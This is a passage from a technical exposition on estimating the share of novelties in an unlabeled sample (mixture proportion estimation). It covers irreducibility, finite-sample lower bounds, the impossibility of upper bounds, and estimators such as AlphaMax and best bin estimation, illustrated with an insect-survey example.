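The rule with the fewest errors flags a case when it is more likely to be novel than nominal, which happens when pX/p0 exceeds 2(1−π). This threshold is 1.5 if π = 0.25 and 1.375 if π = 0.3125. Cell b's ratio of 1.42 lies between them, so the learner cannot decide whether to flag it without knowing π.

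The balanced error is the average of the false positive rate and the fraction of novelties missed. The rule that minimizes it flags every case with pX/p0 above 1, whatever π is. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) studies the harder problem in which both samples are contaminated, and cites a proof that, among measures built from the two error rates, the balanced error is the only one a learner can always minimize there without knowing the shares. The learner still does not know how low the minimum is.

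### Irreducibility

To pick out one explanation, the learner needs an assumption about P1. Blanchard and colleagues assumed in 2010 that P1 contains no hidden portion of P0. Formally, P1 is irreducible with respect to P0 if nobody can write it as

P1 = γP0 + (1−γ)Q

with γ > 0 and Q a probability distribution. They called such a P1 a "proper novelty distribution"; the word "irreducible" came into use later.

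In the running example, (0, 0.8, 0.2) is irreducible because any portion of P0 inside it would put some novelties in cell a, which has none. The alternative (0.12, 0.70, 0.18) is reducible because it equals 0.2 × P0 + 0.8 × (0, 0.8, 0.2).

Irreducibility allows P0 and P1 to overlap, as they do here in cells b and c. It rules out only a P1 that contains a hidden portion of P0, which would require novelties to occur everywhere nominal cases do, at no less than some fixed fraction of the nominal rate.

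### The largest nominal share that fits the data

How much of P0 can we take out of PX? If we remove a share k, the rest of the mixture, rescaled, is

Q = (PX − kP0) / (1−k).

Its total probability is 1 for any k below 1, so Q is a valid distribution as long as it is nowhere negative. That requires k ≤ pX/p0 wherever nominal cases occur. The largest share that we can remove, the maximal nominal share, is therefore

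κ(PX|P0) = ess inf pX/p0.

The essential infimum is the greatest lower bound on the ratio, ignoring sets of cases with probability zero under P0. Ignoring these sets matters for continuous features because changing a density at a single point does not change the distribution. In the running example, the ratios are 0.75, 1.42 and 1.25, so κ(PX|P0) = 0.75. The minimal novelty share, π* = 1 − κ(PX|P0), is 0.25.

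Proposition 5 of the 2010 paper shows that if PX differs from P0, there is exactly one way to write PX as a mixture of P0 and an irreducible distribution. The novelty share in that mixture is π*.

1. *The maximal share is below 1.* If pX/p0 were at least 1 wherever nominal cases occur, pX would be at least as large as p0 everywhere. Both densities have a total of 1, so they would be equal, and we assumed that they differ.
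2. *What remains is irreducible.* Let Q* be the distribution left after removing the maximal share. If Q* contained a portion γ > 0 of P0, we could remove that as well. The total removed would be κ(PX|P0) + π*γ, which is more than the maximum.
3. *No other decomposition will do.* Suppose PX = (1−π)P0 + πP1 is another decomposition. Because π* is the smallest share that fits, π must be larger. Setting the two decompositions equal and solving for P1 gives P1 = (1 − π*/π)P0 + (π*/π)Q*. This contains a positive amount of P0, so it is reducible.

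This version follows Jain and colleagues' argument. The original proof instead uses regions where the ratio is within ε of its infimum, and it also covers distributions without densities.

π* is also the distance of the mixture from the nominal distribution. Blanchard and colleagues noted in 2016 that 1 − κ measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. Researchers on Markov chains call it the separation distance. It depends on the order of the two distributions, because κ(PX|P0) and κ(P0|PX) generally differ.

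### How large the error is when the assumption fails

Dividing the mixture equation by p0 and taking the infimum of both sides gives a formula that Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, use to analyze violations:

κ(PX|P0) = (1−π) + π · κ(P1|P0).

Here κ(P1|P0) is the hidden portion, the largest share of P0 inside the novelty distribution. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

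π* = π · (1 − κ(P1|P0)).

So π* is never above π, and for π > 0 the two are equal exactly when P1 is irreducible. A learner who wrongly assumes irreducibility underestimates the novelty share, with a relative error equal to the hidden portion of P1. If the true share is 0.3125 and 20% of P1 is hidden, the learner's estimate is 0.25. As Jain and colleagues stress, the error changes smoothly with the hidden portion, so a small violation of irreducibility changes the estimate only slightly.

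An underestimate of π makes a detector look better than it is. The hidden novelties have the same distribution as nominal cases, so the detector flags them only at its false positive rate. Write κ for κ(P1|P0), and d* for the detection rate that the learner calculates from π*. The true rate is then

d = (1−κ)d* + κF0.

In the running example, the true detection rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. A detector said to catch 95% of novelties at a false positive rate of 5% would catch only 77% if a fifth of them were hidden.

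One can avoid the problem by definition. Blanchard and colleagues suggested in 2010 that π should mean the smallest share of novelties that can explain the difference between P0 and PX. This convention loses no generality, since every mixture has a canonical decomposition. The 2016 paper gives a further argument for the case where both samples are contaminated. There, irreducibility in both directions is the only convention that

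- works for every pair of distinct samples,
- treats the two samples alike,
- gives shares that do not jump when the true shares change slightly, and
- recovers the same two components after someone mixes them slightly.

These are good reasons to make irreducibility the default, but they don't show that it holds for the insects. An ecologist who wants to know how many specimens belong to unknown species needs to count the lookalikes too, and π* leaves them out.

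### What the assumption means for individual cases

Zhu and colleagues give an equivalent condition that is easier to judge. The highest probability of being nominal that any case reaches, again ignoring sets of probability zero, is

(1−π) / κ(PX|P0).

Under irreducibility the denominator is 1−π, so the ratio equals 1. The assumption thus means that some cases are nominal with probability arbitrarily close to one. If π = 0.25, every insect in cell a is certainly nominal. If π = 0.3125, an insect in cell a is nominal with probability 0.6875/0.75 ≈ 92%, and no cell has a higher probability.

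Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, consider the assumption reasonable for many classification problems. In handwriting recognition, for example, some 7s look like 1s, but a very clear 7 could not be anything else. The assumption may also hold in the insect survey. Many known species may have unknown lookalikes, but one common known species with unmistakable markings is enough to make P1 irreducible.

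*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) describes irreducibility as failing when every case that could be nominal also has at least a small fixed probability of belonging to the unknown class. Zhu and colleagues give an example from marketing, where the known component is the customers who bought a product and the unknown component is those who did not. When the data include only a few demographic features, even the most promising customer may decide not to buy, so no profile guarantees a purchase.

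### Novelties with a normal distribution

Normal distributions show how the answer can depend on the spread of the novelties. Let P0 be N(0, 1) and let P1 have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

log(p1/p0) = x²/2 − (x−μ)²/(2σ²) − log σ.

The coefficient of x² is (1 − 1/σ²)/2, and its sign decides the matter.

If σ < 1, the x² coefficient is negative, so the ratio falls to zero in both tails and P1 is irreducible. If σ = 1, the x² terms cancel and leave μx − μ²/2. When μ ≠ 0, this falls without limit as x moves away from zero on the side opposite μ, so the ratio approaches zero there. Novelties that are no wider than the nominal distribution and have a different mean are therefore irreducible, as Sanderson and Scott state. The 2016 paper by Blanchard and colleagues reverses this condition in one sentence, although its illustrated example is correct.

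If σ > 1, the coefficient is positive, so the ratio grows in both tails and has a lowest point in between, at x = −μ/(σ²−1). Its value there is the hidden portion:

κ(P1|P0) = (1/σ) · exp(−μ² / (2(σ²−1))).

For μ = 3 and σ = 2, the density ratio p1/p0 is lowest at x = −1, where it gives κ(P1|P0) = 0.5e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.112. A true share of π = 0.2 therefore appears as 0.2 × 0.888 ≈ 0.178. Even at x = −1, where a case is most likely to be nominal, it has a 2.7% chance of being novel.

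The hidden portion falls quickly as the means move apart. With σ = 2 and π = 0.2:

| Mean of the novelties | κ(P1\|P0) | Apparent share, π* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.423 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.178 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.200 |

Irreducibility can fail with almost no effect on the estimate of π, the share of novelties. Novelties six standard deviations away are reducible, but the error in π is about 0.1% of its value. With μ = 3 and σ = 1.1, the portion of the novelty distribution hidden in the nominal distribution is less than one part in a billion.

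Irreducibility can also hold but be of little use. If the novelties follow N(1, 1), they are irreducible, but p1/p0 drops below 0.01 only for x below about −4.1. About one nominal case in 50,000 falls there. A sample of a few thousand cases would probably contain none, so a learner would have to estimate κ from regions where the ratio is still well above zero.

This example also shows that both densities can be positive everywhere without breaking the assumption, which fails only when their ratio has a positive lower bound. The appendix of *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* infers such a bound from nonzero densities, but that does not follow.

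We may not need irreducibility if we know the shape of the distributions. Jain and colleagues prove that a family of candidate novelty distributions makes π identifiable exactly when no member of the family is a mixture of P0 and another member. The normal distributions other than P0 form such a family, because a mixture of two different normal distributions is never normal. If we knew that the novelties were normally distributed, we could recover π = 0.2 in the example with μ = 3 and σ = 2. But real novelties come from many unknown sources, so we can rarely justify such a specific assumption.

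### Diffuse novelties and coarse features

Irreducibility fails if p0 is bounded above and novelties are spread evenly over the whole nominal region. In that case p1 is a positive constant there, so p1/p0 is bounded below by a positive number and P1 is reducible. People often picture the unknown as something that could appear anywhere, and the inductive method also implicitly assumes evenly spread novelties.

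If the novel insects in the running example are spread evenly, a third of them fall in each cell. The ratio p1/p0 is then lowest in cell a, at 0.333/0.6 = 0.56. More than half of the novelty distribution can therefore be attributed to P0, so a true novelty share of 25% appears as 11%.

Zhu and colleagues describe a case from gamma-ray spectroscopy. The known component is the energy spectrum of a source such as cesium-137, which a laboratory can record, and the unknown component is background radiation, which varies with the surroundings. The background usually covers a wider range of energies than the source. Since detectors sort energies into a finite number of bins, every bin with counts from the source also contains some background, and the ratio of background to source has a positive minimum. Any method that relies on irreducibility will then attribute some of the background to the source.

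A diffuse P1 is sometimes irreducible only because of extremely rare cases. Let P0 be N(0, 1) and let the novelties be uniform between −5 and 5. Nominal cases fall outside that range about six times in ten million and novelties never do, so P1 is irreducible. But in any sample of ordinary size, the lowest ratio of P1's density to P0's that the learner can observe is about 0.25, near x = 0, so a true share of 0.2 would look like 0.15.

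The choice of features also affects π*. Jain and colleagues prove that no transformation of the data can lower the maximal nominal share, so discarding information cannot increase π*. Suppose the camera cannot distinguish cells a and b. The merged cell holds 90% of nominal insects and 80% of novelties, a novelty-to-nominal ratio of 0.89, while cell c still has a ratio of 2. The novelties were irreducible with three cells, but now 89% of their distribution is hidden, so π* is only 0.028 when π = 0.25.

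Extra features can reduce the hidden portion. If the features are independent within each class, the hidden portion is the product of the values for the single features, so ten features with a value of 0.25 each bring it down to about one in a million. But the region where the ratio comes close to its minimum may then be small and hard to find from a finite sample.

### Stronger conditions

Many methods assume more than irreducibility because the extra structure makes estimation easier. Three conditions are common, and each implies the ones below it in this table.

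| Condition | Requirement | Example that meets it but not the condition above |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Nominal cases and novelties never occur in the same region | |
| Anchor set | Some region has positive probability under P0 and none under P1 | Running example with π = 0.25 (cell a is the anchor set) |
| Irreducibility | p1/p0 has an essential infimum of zero | N(0, 1) and N(3, 1) |

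Disjoint supports would mean that a perfect detector exists, which can be guaranteed in few applications. An anchor set requires certainty in only one region. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) assumes that an anchor set exists and proves this equivalent to a version of irreducibility in which the ratio p1/p0 reaches zero on a region of positive probability. The two normal distributions have no anchor set because their ratio approaches zero without reaching it. When the features can take only finitely many values, as with the three cells, the ratio always reaches its minimum, so an anchor set exists exactly when P1 is irreducible.

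Bekker and Davis also treat irreducibility as the weakest of the usual assumptions for estimating the class prior. The assumptions are ranked only by which ones imply the others, so a stronger assumption does not always help a learner more. For example, an anchor set with a probability of one in a million satisfies the middle condition but would help less than the two normal distributions, for which p1/p0 is below 0.01 for almost half of nominal cases.

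### Can the data reveal a violation?

The learner generally cannot tell from P0 and PX alone whether P1 is irreducible. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) explain in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that these distributions determine at most κ(PX|P0), and that checking irreducibility also requires knowing π or P1. In the running example, the samples have the same distribution whether π is 0.25 and P1 is irreducible or π is 0.3125 and P1 is reducible, so any test of irreducibility rejects equally often in both cases. A test that wrongly rejects the irreducible P1 5% of the time also rejects the reducible one only 5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

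The one exception, which is of little practical interest, is when κ(PX|P0) = 0. The formula for κ then forces both π = 1 and κ(P1|P0) = 0. We can then tell from the data that P1 is irreducible, but only because the unlabeled sample contains no nominal cases.

Kanamori and colleagues note that anchor sets are even harder to confirm, because no finite sample can establish that a region has exactly zero probability. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) likewise say that irreducibility is generally difficult to verify and that no studies have done so. The two papers share authors, and both propose independence assumptions that a user can check against data.

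An expert could help tell the explanations apart by labeling a few of the cases that seem most certainly nominal, since the explanations differ most clearly there. In the running example, these cases are in cell a, where 8.3% of unlabeled insects are novel if π = 0.3125 and none are if π = 0.25. If 8.3% were novel, a taxonomist who examined 50 randomly chosen insects from that cell would have about a 1% chance of finding no novelty. This check needs an expert who can recognize an unknown species by means other than the recorded features, such as dissection or a DNA test. Without such an expert, a finite sample can support a lower bound on π, but an upper bound must be based on what the user knows about the novelties.

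## What can a finite sample say about the share of novelties?

A learner can compute a lower bound on π that holds with high probability whatever P0 and P1 are. Irreducibility alone does not guarantee a comparable upper bound.

### A lower bound from any detector

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate R0 below 1 and leaves a fraction RX of the mixture unflagged. Nominal cases make up 1−π of the mixture, and the detector leaves a fraction 1−R0 of them unflagged. These cases are part of RX, so (1−π)(1−R0) ≤ RX. Solving for π gives the inequality in Theorem 6 of the 2010 paper by Blanchard and colleagues:

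π ≥ 1 − RX/(1−R0).

In the running example, where π = 0.25, three detectors give these bounds:

| Cells flagged | R0 | RX | Lower bound on π |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.028 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.179 |
| b and c | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The bound falls short of π when the detector misses novelties, because it counts every unflagged case as nominal. If R1 is the fraction of novelties missed, the bound equals π(1 − R1/(1−R0)). Flagging only cell b misses 20% of novelties and leaves 70% of nominal cases unflagged, so the bound is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, below π. Flagging both b and c misses no novelties, so the bound equals π.

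A good bound therefore needs an unflagged region where novelties are very rare compared with nominal cases. If P1 is irreducible, there are regions where the ratio of novelties to nominal cases is as small as we like. This implies the second part of Theorem 6, which states that the highest bound over all possible detectors is π.

The same quantity appears in the ROC curve for telling the mixture from nominal cases. This curve plots the share of the mixture that a detector flags, 1−RX, against its false positive rate, R0. A line from a detector's point on the curve to the corner (1, 1), where the detector flags everything, has slope RX/(1−R0). The lower bound on π is one minus this slope, so the flattest line gives the largest bound.

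In the running example, the optimal curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.3, 0.425) and (0.4, 0.55) to (1, 1). Its three segments have slopes of 1.42, 1.25 and 0.75, the ratios pX/p0 in cells b, c and a. The last slope is the maximal nominal share, κ(PX|P0). Blanchard and colleagues showed in 2016 that κ(PX|P0) is generally the slope of the optimal curve at its right-hand end.

### Allowing for sampling error

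The learner has only estimates of R0 and RX. Suppose that, with probability at least 1−δ for each sample, the estimated rates of all the rules in its set are within ε_m of the truth on the clean sample and within ε_n on the unlabeled one. Theorem 7 of the 2010 paper makes the least favorable correction to each rate:

π̂₋ = 1 − min over f of (R̂X(f) + ε_n) / (1 − R̂0(f) − ε_m).

The minimum is over rules with a positive denominator. π̂₋ is at most π with probability at least 1−2δ. The error limits must hold for all rules at once, because the learner picks the rule with the highest bound after looking at the data.

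With an error of 0.02 in each rate, flagging b and c gives 1 − 0.47/0.58 ≈ 0.19 instead of 0.25. The sample size needed to keep the error to 0.02 depends heavily on the formula used. With only three cells, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, requires about 6,000 cases in each sample for δ = 0.05. The paper's general formula, 3√((V log(n+1) + log(2/δ))/n), requires about a million.

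A small unflagged region brings the bound closer to π but makes it more sensitive to sampling error. Let the nominal distribution be N(0, 1), the novelties N(1, 1) and π = 0.25, and flag every case above a threshold:

| Threshold | Nominal cases unflagged | Bound with exact rates | Bound with errors of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.101 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.171 | 0.094 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.214 | none |
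| −2 | 2% | 0.235 | none |

A learner with perfect knowledge would keep moving the threshold left, but with errors of 0.02, the best threshold is near 0 and the bound is less than half of π.

A single error limit for all rules is looser than necessary here, because the estimated probability of a rare event has a smaller absolute error than that of a common one. With 6,000 cases in each sample and an allowance of two standard errors, the threshold of −1 gives a bound of 0.11 instead of none. In 2016, Blanchard and colleagues took advantage of this by training a classifier on a fifth of each sample, computing exact binomial confidence limits on the remaining data at a series of thresholds, and taking the flattest line to the corner. In four tests on waveforms and handwritten digits, with both samples contaminated, all eight estimated contamination shares were within 0.033 of the truth. A strict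 guarantee would also require dividing δ among the thresholds.

Under Theorem 8, the bound also converges to π for every P0 and every irreducible P1. The learner lowers δ as the samples grow and takes the best bound over a sequence of increasingly rich sets of rules, which must eventually approximate any rule. The 2016 paper corrects one detail by requiring, for convergence with probability one, that the logarithm of the larger sample size grow more slowly than the smaller sample size. Otherwise a very large unlabeled sample, which lowers δ, would inflate the error allowance for a small clean one. Convergence in probability, which is weaker, does not need this condition.

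The lower bound is valid without irreducibility, because its derivation uses only one fact about P1, that the share of novelties a detector misses cannot be negative. Irreducibility is needed only for the bound to converge to π. If P1 is reducible, the bound converges to the minimal novelty share, π*, which is smaller than π. In the running example, the lower bound of 0.19 is therefore valid whether the true share is 0.25 or 0.3125.

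The lower bound depends on independent draws and on nominal cases having the same distribution in both samples. Suppose motion blur moves a tenth of the nominal insects in cell a to cell b, and the batch contains no novelties. The cell probabilities in the batch are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.1, and with enough data the lower bound on π rises to 0.1, although the true value is 0.

### Testing whether there are any novelties

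If π̂₋ is above zero, the learner can conclude that the unlabeled sample contains novelties (Corollary 11 of the 2010 paper). The corollary states a confidence of 1−δ, but Theorem 7 supports only 1−2δ. Deciding whether π = 0 is the same as deciding whether P0 and PX are equal, which statisticians call the two-sample problem.

The bound from Theorem 6 can be written as the difference between the shares of mixture and nominal cases flagged, divided by 1−R0. So π̂₋ is positive exactly when some rule flags a larger share of the unlabeled sample than of the clean one, by more than ε_n + ε_m. Flagging b and c in the running example gives a difference of 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, well above the required 0.04. The expected difference is 0.6π, so with these error limits the test will usually miss a novelty share below about 7%, and a negative result does not show that the batch is free of novelties.

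Whether the test detects novelties can depend on the threshold. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) gives an example with 12 features, 10,000 cases per sample and a novelty share of 1%. The novelties differ from nominal cases by three standard deviations in two of the features. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a random forest flagged 4,850 unlabeled cases and 4,879 clean ones, which is no evidence of novelties (p = 0.65). The thousands of nominal cases it flagged made the small group of novelties undetectable. At a threshold of 0.7, it flagged 75 unlabeled cases and only 13 clean ones (p = 0.0009).

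Michel and Näf also repeat an old warning that two real samples almost never have exactly the same distribution, so a test with enough data will nearly always reject. They recommend reporting how large the difference must be, measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. The distance between PX and P0 is π times the distance between P1 and P0, so it never exceeds π, and a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on π. Their method, which adapts the cutoff to the data, gives 0.0022 in the example, about a fifth of the true share. Even with perfect data, the distance in the insect example would be only 0.15. Dividing by 1−R0 = 0.6, as Theorem 6 does, recovers the full 0.25.

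Another approach puts a lower bound on the number of novelties in the batch instead of estimating π. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, use a classifier to score the unlabeled cases and some held-back clean cases, then rank all the scores together. If every unlabeled case is nominal, all orders are equally likely, and a rank test can check for departures from this. In principle, the method applies such a test to every subset of the batch. The lower bound is the size of the batch minus the size of the largest subset that the test does not reject. If that subset has 960 of the batch's 1,000 cases, the lower bound is 40 novelties.

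This works because the truly nominal cases form one of the subsets. A test at the 10% level rejects that subset at most 10% of the time. When the test does not reject it, the largest unrejected subset is at least as large, so the bound cannot exceed the true number of novelties. Shortcuts avoid testing every subset. The guarantee assumes only that nominal scores from the two samples are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them does not change their joint distribution. It requires no assumption about the novelties.

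Magnani and colleagues use separate data to choose the classifier and the rank test, because trying many combinations and reporting the most striking result leads to false detections. On batches of 10,000 particle collisions, their bounds were much more informative than the number of collisions a standard procedure could identify individually.

### Why there is no similar upper bound

Imagine that one known species has a wing pattern so rare that only one nominal insect in a million shows it. Call this pattern D. A survey collects a batch of 10,000 insects, and we compare two possibilities:

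- All the insects belong to known species, so π = 0.
- All the insects belong to unknown species, so π = 1. They have the same distribution as the known ones except that they never show pattern D.

The novelties in the second case are irreducible, because any hidden portion of P0 would include some insects with pattern D. But if π = 0, the batch has a 99% chance of containing no insect with pattern D, and such a batch has the same distribution as one from the second case. The clean sample has the same distribution in both cases, so it does not help distinguish them.

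Suppose a method produces an upper limit on π that is valid at least 95% of the time for all distributions. When π = 1, the limit can be below 1 at most 5% of the time. When π = 0, the data are almost the same, so the limit can be below 1 at most about 6% of the time, and making D still rarer brings this down to 5%. The method must therefore give an upper limit of 100% in at least 95% of batches that contain no novelties.

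Theorem 9 of the 2010 paper extends this to any starting mixture, provided that P0 is "weakly diffuse", meaning that some events have arbitrarily small positive probability under P0. Every distribution with a continuous part meets this condition. The construction removes a very improbable region D from the whole mixture and treats everything that remains as novel.

(The published proof removes D only from the nominal part and says that the result is irreducible because both of its parts are. That step can fail. In the three-cell example, one distribution might avoid cell a and another cell b, yet a mixture of the two occurs in every cell and is reducible. Removing D from the novelties as well repairs the proof.)

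The lower and upper limits differ because κ(PX|P0) is the lowest value of pX/p0. A sample can show that this ratio is low in some region, which proves that novelties are present, but it cannot rule out an even lower ratio in a region too rare to have appeared in the sample.

The theorem does not apply when the features have a fixed, finite number of values. With three cells and errors of 0.02, the ratio pX/p0 is at least 0.43/0.62 = 0.69 in cell a and higher in the others. If P1 is irreducible, π is then at most 0.31, and the lower bound puts it between 0.19 and 0.31. If P1 is reducible, the upper limit applies only to π*. If a fourth cell contained 1% of nominal insects, errors of 0.02 would allow a ratio of zero there, and the upper limit would no longer be informative.

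### No guaranteed rate of convergence

The same two cases also restrict ordinary estimates of π, not only strict limits on it. If an estimator returns a value close to 0 when π = 0, it will nearly always do so when π = 1 as well. Its average errors in the two cases must add up to almost 1, so at least one of them is nearly 0.5 or larger.

Corollary 10 of the 2010 paper states that if the set of possible feature values is infinite, then for every estimator and every pair of sample sizes, there is a distribution for which the average error is at least about 1/6. The two-case argument raises this bound to 1/2 in the limit as D becomes rarer. An estimator that always answers 0.5 has the same worst-case error without using any data.

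This is compatible with Theorem 8, which concerns a fixed pair of distributions and growing samples. If D had a probability of one in a million and each sample had a hundred million cases, the clean sample would contain about 100 insects with pattern D and the unlabeled sample none. For a detector that leaves only D unflagged, 95% binomial limits on the two rates would then give a lower bound on π of about 0.96. But a learner with a hundred million cases could still miss an even rarer pattern, so no sample size is enough for all distributions. To guarantee a rate of convergence, the learner needs a stronger assumption than irreducibility, such as an anchor set.

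## Which algorithms estimate the share, and under what conditions?

Nearly all estimators of the novelty share compute the maximal nominal share, κ(PX|P0), and subtract it from 1. Under irreducibility the result is π; otherwise it is the smaller π*. The maximal nominal share is also the infimum, over all regions S with P0(S) > 0, of

PX(S)/P0(S).

A learner cannot put sample fractions directly into this formula, because any region that happens to contain one clean case and no unlabeled ones has an estimated ratio of zero, which would imply that the whole batch is novel. The estimators differ mainly in how they prevent such regions from determining the minimum. Some search only a limited set of regions or penalize those with few clean cases. Others try different values of π and look for the point where the fit to the data becomes poor.

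The estimate of π is too high when noise makes the minimum ratio too low. Allowances for sampling error push the estimate down, as does choosing a region where novelties occur, because the ratio there exceeds 1−π.

### Searching the feature space

Novelties never occur in an anchor set A, so PX(A)/P0(A) is exactly 1−π. If the learner knows A, it only has to estimate two proportions, and the error of each shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size. In the running example, where π = 0.25, cell a is an anchor set. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the estimate of π has a standard error of about 0.03. If cell a held only 1% of nominal insects, the standard error would be 0.36.

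In practice, the learner has to find the anchor set. Scott proved in 2015 that if an anchor set exists, the estimator of Blanchard and colleagues, which searches increasingly rich sets of rules, converges at the rate 1/√min(m, n). Scott also showed that searching simple regions such as balls is enough. But Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that the computation grows like N^d for N cases with d features, which is on the order of 10^30 steps for 1,000 cases and ten features.

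Scott's practical version therefore uses a classifier's ROC curve, with binomial confidence limits and the flattest line to the corner, much as Blanchard and colleagues did in 2016. This version is fast in high dimensions, but the proof does not cover it, and nobody has worked out how classifier errors affect it. It tends to underestimate π because it reports a confidence limit. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that Scott's code does not divide δ among the thresholds, and that dividing it makes the bias substantially larger.

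TIcE (Bekker and Davis, 2018) uses a decision tree to split the feature space repeatedly and find a region where clean cases are as common as possible relative to unlabeled ones. The proportions in that region give the estimate. If the tree misses the anchor set, some novelties remain in the region and the estimate of π is too low. Garg and colleagues report that the method does poorly in high dimensions.

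### Subtracting nominal cases with a kernel

Ramaswamy and colleagues try different values s for the novelty share. For each s, they consider the remainder Q_s = (PX − (1−s)P0)/s, which is a valid distribution only if s is at least π*.

To check this without dividing the data into cells, the method uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two cases are. Averaging k(X, y) over a distribution gives a function of y called the distribution's kernel mean embedding. The learner can estimate it by averaging over a sample. The embedding of a mixture is the same mixture of embeddings, so the two samples are enough to compute the embedding of Q_s. The procedure has three steps:

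1. Out of five Gaussian kernels of different widths, choose the one that puts the embeddings of the two samples furthest apart.
2. For a given s, find the weights on the m + n observed cases whose embedding comes closest to that of Q_s, and record the distance. The weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, which makes this a quadratic program.
3. The distance stays near zero while s is above π* and grows once s falls below it. Search for the point where the slope passes a threshold.

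The algorithm searches over λ = 1/s, where s is the novelty share. KM1 sets the slope threshold to 1/√min(m, n). KM2 sets it to a weighted average of the slope at λ = 1 (weight 0.8) and the slope for very large λ (weight 0.2). The published version searches only up to λ = 10, so it cannot return a novelty share below 10% unless the user raises that limit.

The convergence proof needs a softened version of the anchor set, which Ramaswamy and colleagues call separability. Some function h, of norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space, must satisfy

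E₁[h] ≤ inf h + β ≤ E₀[h] − ρ,

where E₁ and E₀ are averages over novelties and nominal cases. In other words, h is within a tolerance β of its minimum on the average novelty and higher by at least a margin ρ on the average nominal case. If β = 0, the error shrinks like 1/√min(m, n). If β > 0, an error proportional to β/ρ can remain, in the direction of a π that is too low. When an anchor set exists, a Gaussian kernel can make β/ρ as small as desired. The estimate then converges to π, but without a known rate.

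The guarantee applies only to large samples. For π = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5, the theorem requires about a million cases in each sample for 80% confidence, even with a threshold in the middle of the permitted range. That range depends on π and ρ, which the user does not know, so KM1 and KM2 use rules of thumb to choose the threshold. The kernel matrix has (m + n)² entries, or 10 billion for 100,000 cases in total.

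### Replacing each case with a score

Estimating densities or distances is much easier in one dimension. Jain and colleagues therefore train a classifier to separate the two samples and keep only its score for each case. An ideal classifier's score is a one-to-one function of pX/p0, and they prove that replacing the cases with such scores leaves κ(PX|P0) unchanged. A worse score can only raise κ, so methods based on scores tend to underestimate π when the classifier is poor.

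The AlphaMax algorithm sorts the scores into histogram bins. For each candidate nominal share from 0.01 to 0.99, it chooses the fraction of each bin to treat as nominal so that the nominal total matches that share and the fit to both samples is as good as possible. In the running example, a nominal share of 0.75 fits perfectly if all of cell a, 53% of cell b and 60% of cell c are nominal. For any larger share, cell a is too small and the likelihood drops. AlphaMax smooths the likelihood curve with running medians and returns the share where the slope changes most sharply.

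Jain and colleagues do not prove that AlphaMax converges. They tested it on 12 real datasets against a Gaussian mixture model and a 2008 method by Elkan and Noto, which is correct only if nominal cases and novelties never overlap. AlphaMax had the lowest error on ten of the datasets. Jain and colleagues suggest that a user with a single dataset inspect the likelihood curve, since a gradual bend is a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

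Ivanov's DEDPUL starts from the same scores. It converts them into each unlabeled case's probability of being nominal under a trial share, resets the share to the average of these probabilities, and repeats. Garg and colleagues criticize it for depending on a good classifier and on several tuning choices. It also lacks a convergence guarantee, and Ivanov concedes that it often returns zero and then has to use another estimator.

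In *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Lin and Long (2018) estimate the nominal share with existing estimators from multiple hypothesis testing. These apply because, once each case is reduced to a single number, the nominal share plays the same role as the proportion of true null hypotheses among many tests. Lin and Long prove that two of these estimators are consistent in this setting and provide versions without tuning parameters.

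### Best bin estimation

Garg and colleagues use the classifier scores more directly. Let a low score mean that a case looks nominal. For each threshold t, let G0(t) and GX(t) be the fractions of clean and unlabeled cases that score at most t. These cases form a "bin". The procedure, best bin estimation, is:

1. Train a classifier to separate clean from unlabeled cases, and score cases held back from training.
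2. For each t, compute the ratio GX(t)/G0(t).
3. Add an allowance for sampling error, (1+γ)/G0(t) × (√(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2m)), where γ is a small constant such as 0.01.
4. Choose the t with the lowest sum, and report the ratio at that t, without the allowance, as the nominal share.

Suppose a classifier has scored 200 clean insects and 200 unlabeled ones, of which 50 are novel. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the calculation at six thresholds is:

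| Threshold | Clean cases in bin | Unlabeled cases in bin | Ratio | Allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 9.70 | 9.95 |
| 0.40 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 1.29 | 1.96 |
| 0.45 | 80 | 58 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 |
| 0.50 | 120 | 91 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| 0.60 | 160 | 136 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.19 |

The sum is lowest at 0.50, where the ratio is 91/120 = 0.758, so the estimated novelty share is 0.24. Taking the lowest ratio without an allowance would give 0.75, based on five insects. Scott's version, with a 95% limit on each fraction, would give about 0.06, because its estimate is the cautious figure itself.

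The estimate is this close to the true 0.25 partly by luck, because the ratio has a standard error of about 0.07. The choice of bin could also easily have been different, since the sum at 0.60 is almost as low, and that bin would have given an estimate of 0.15.

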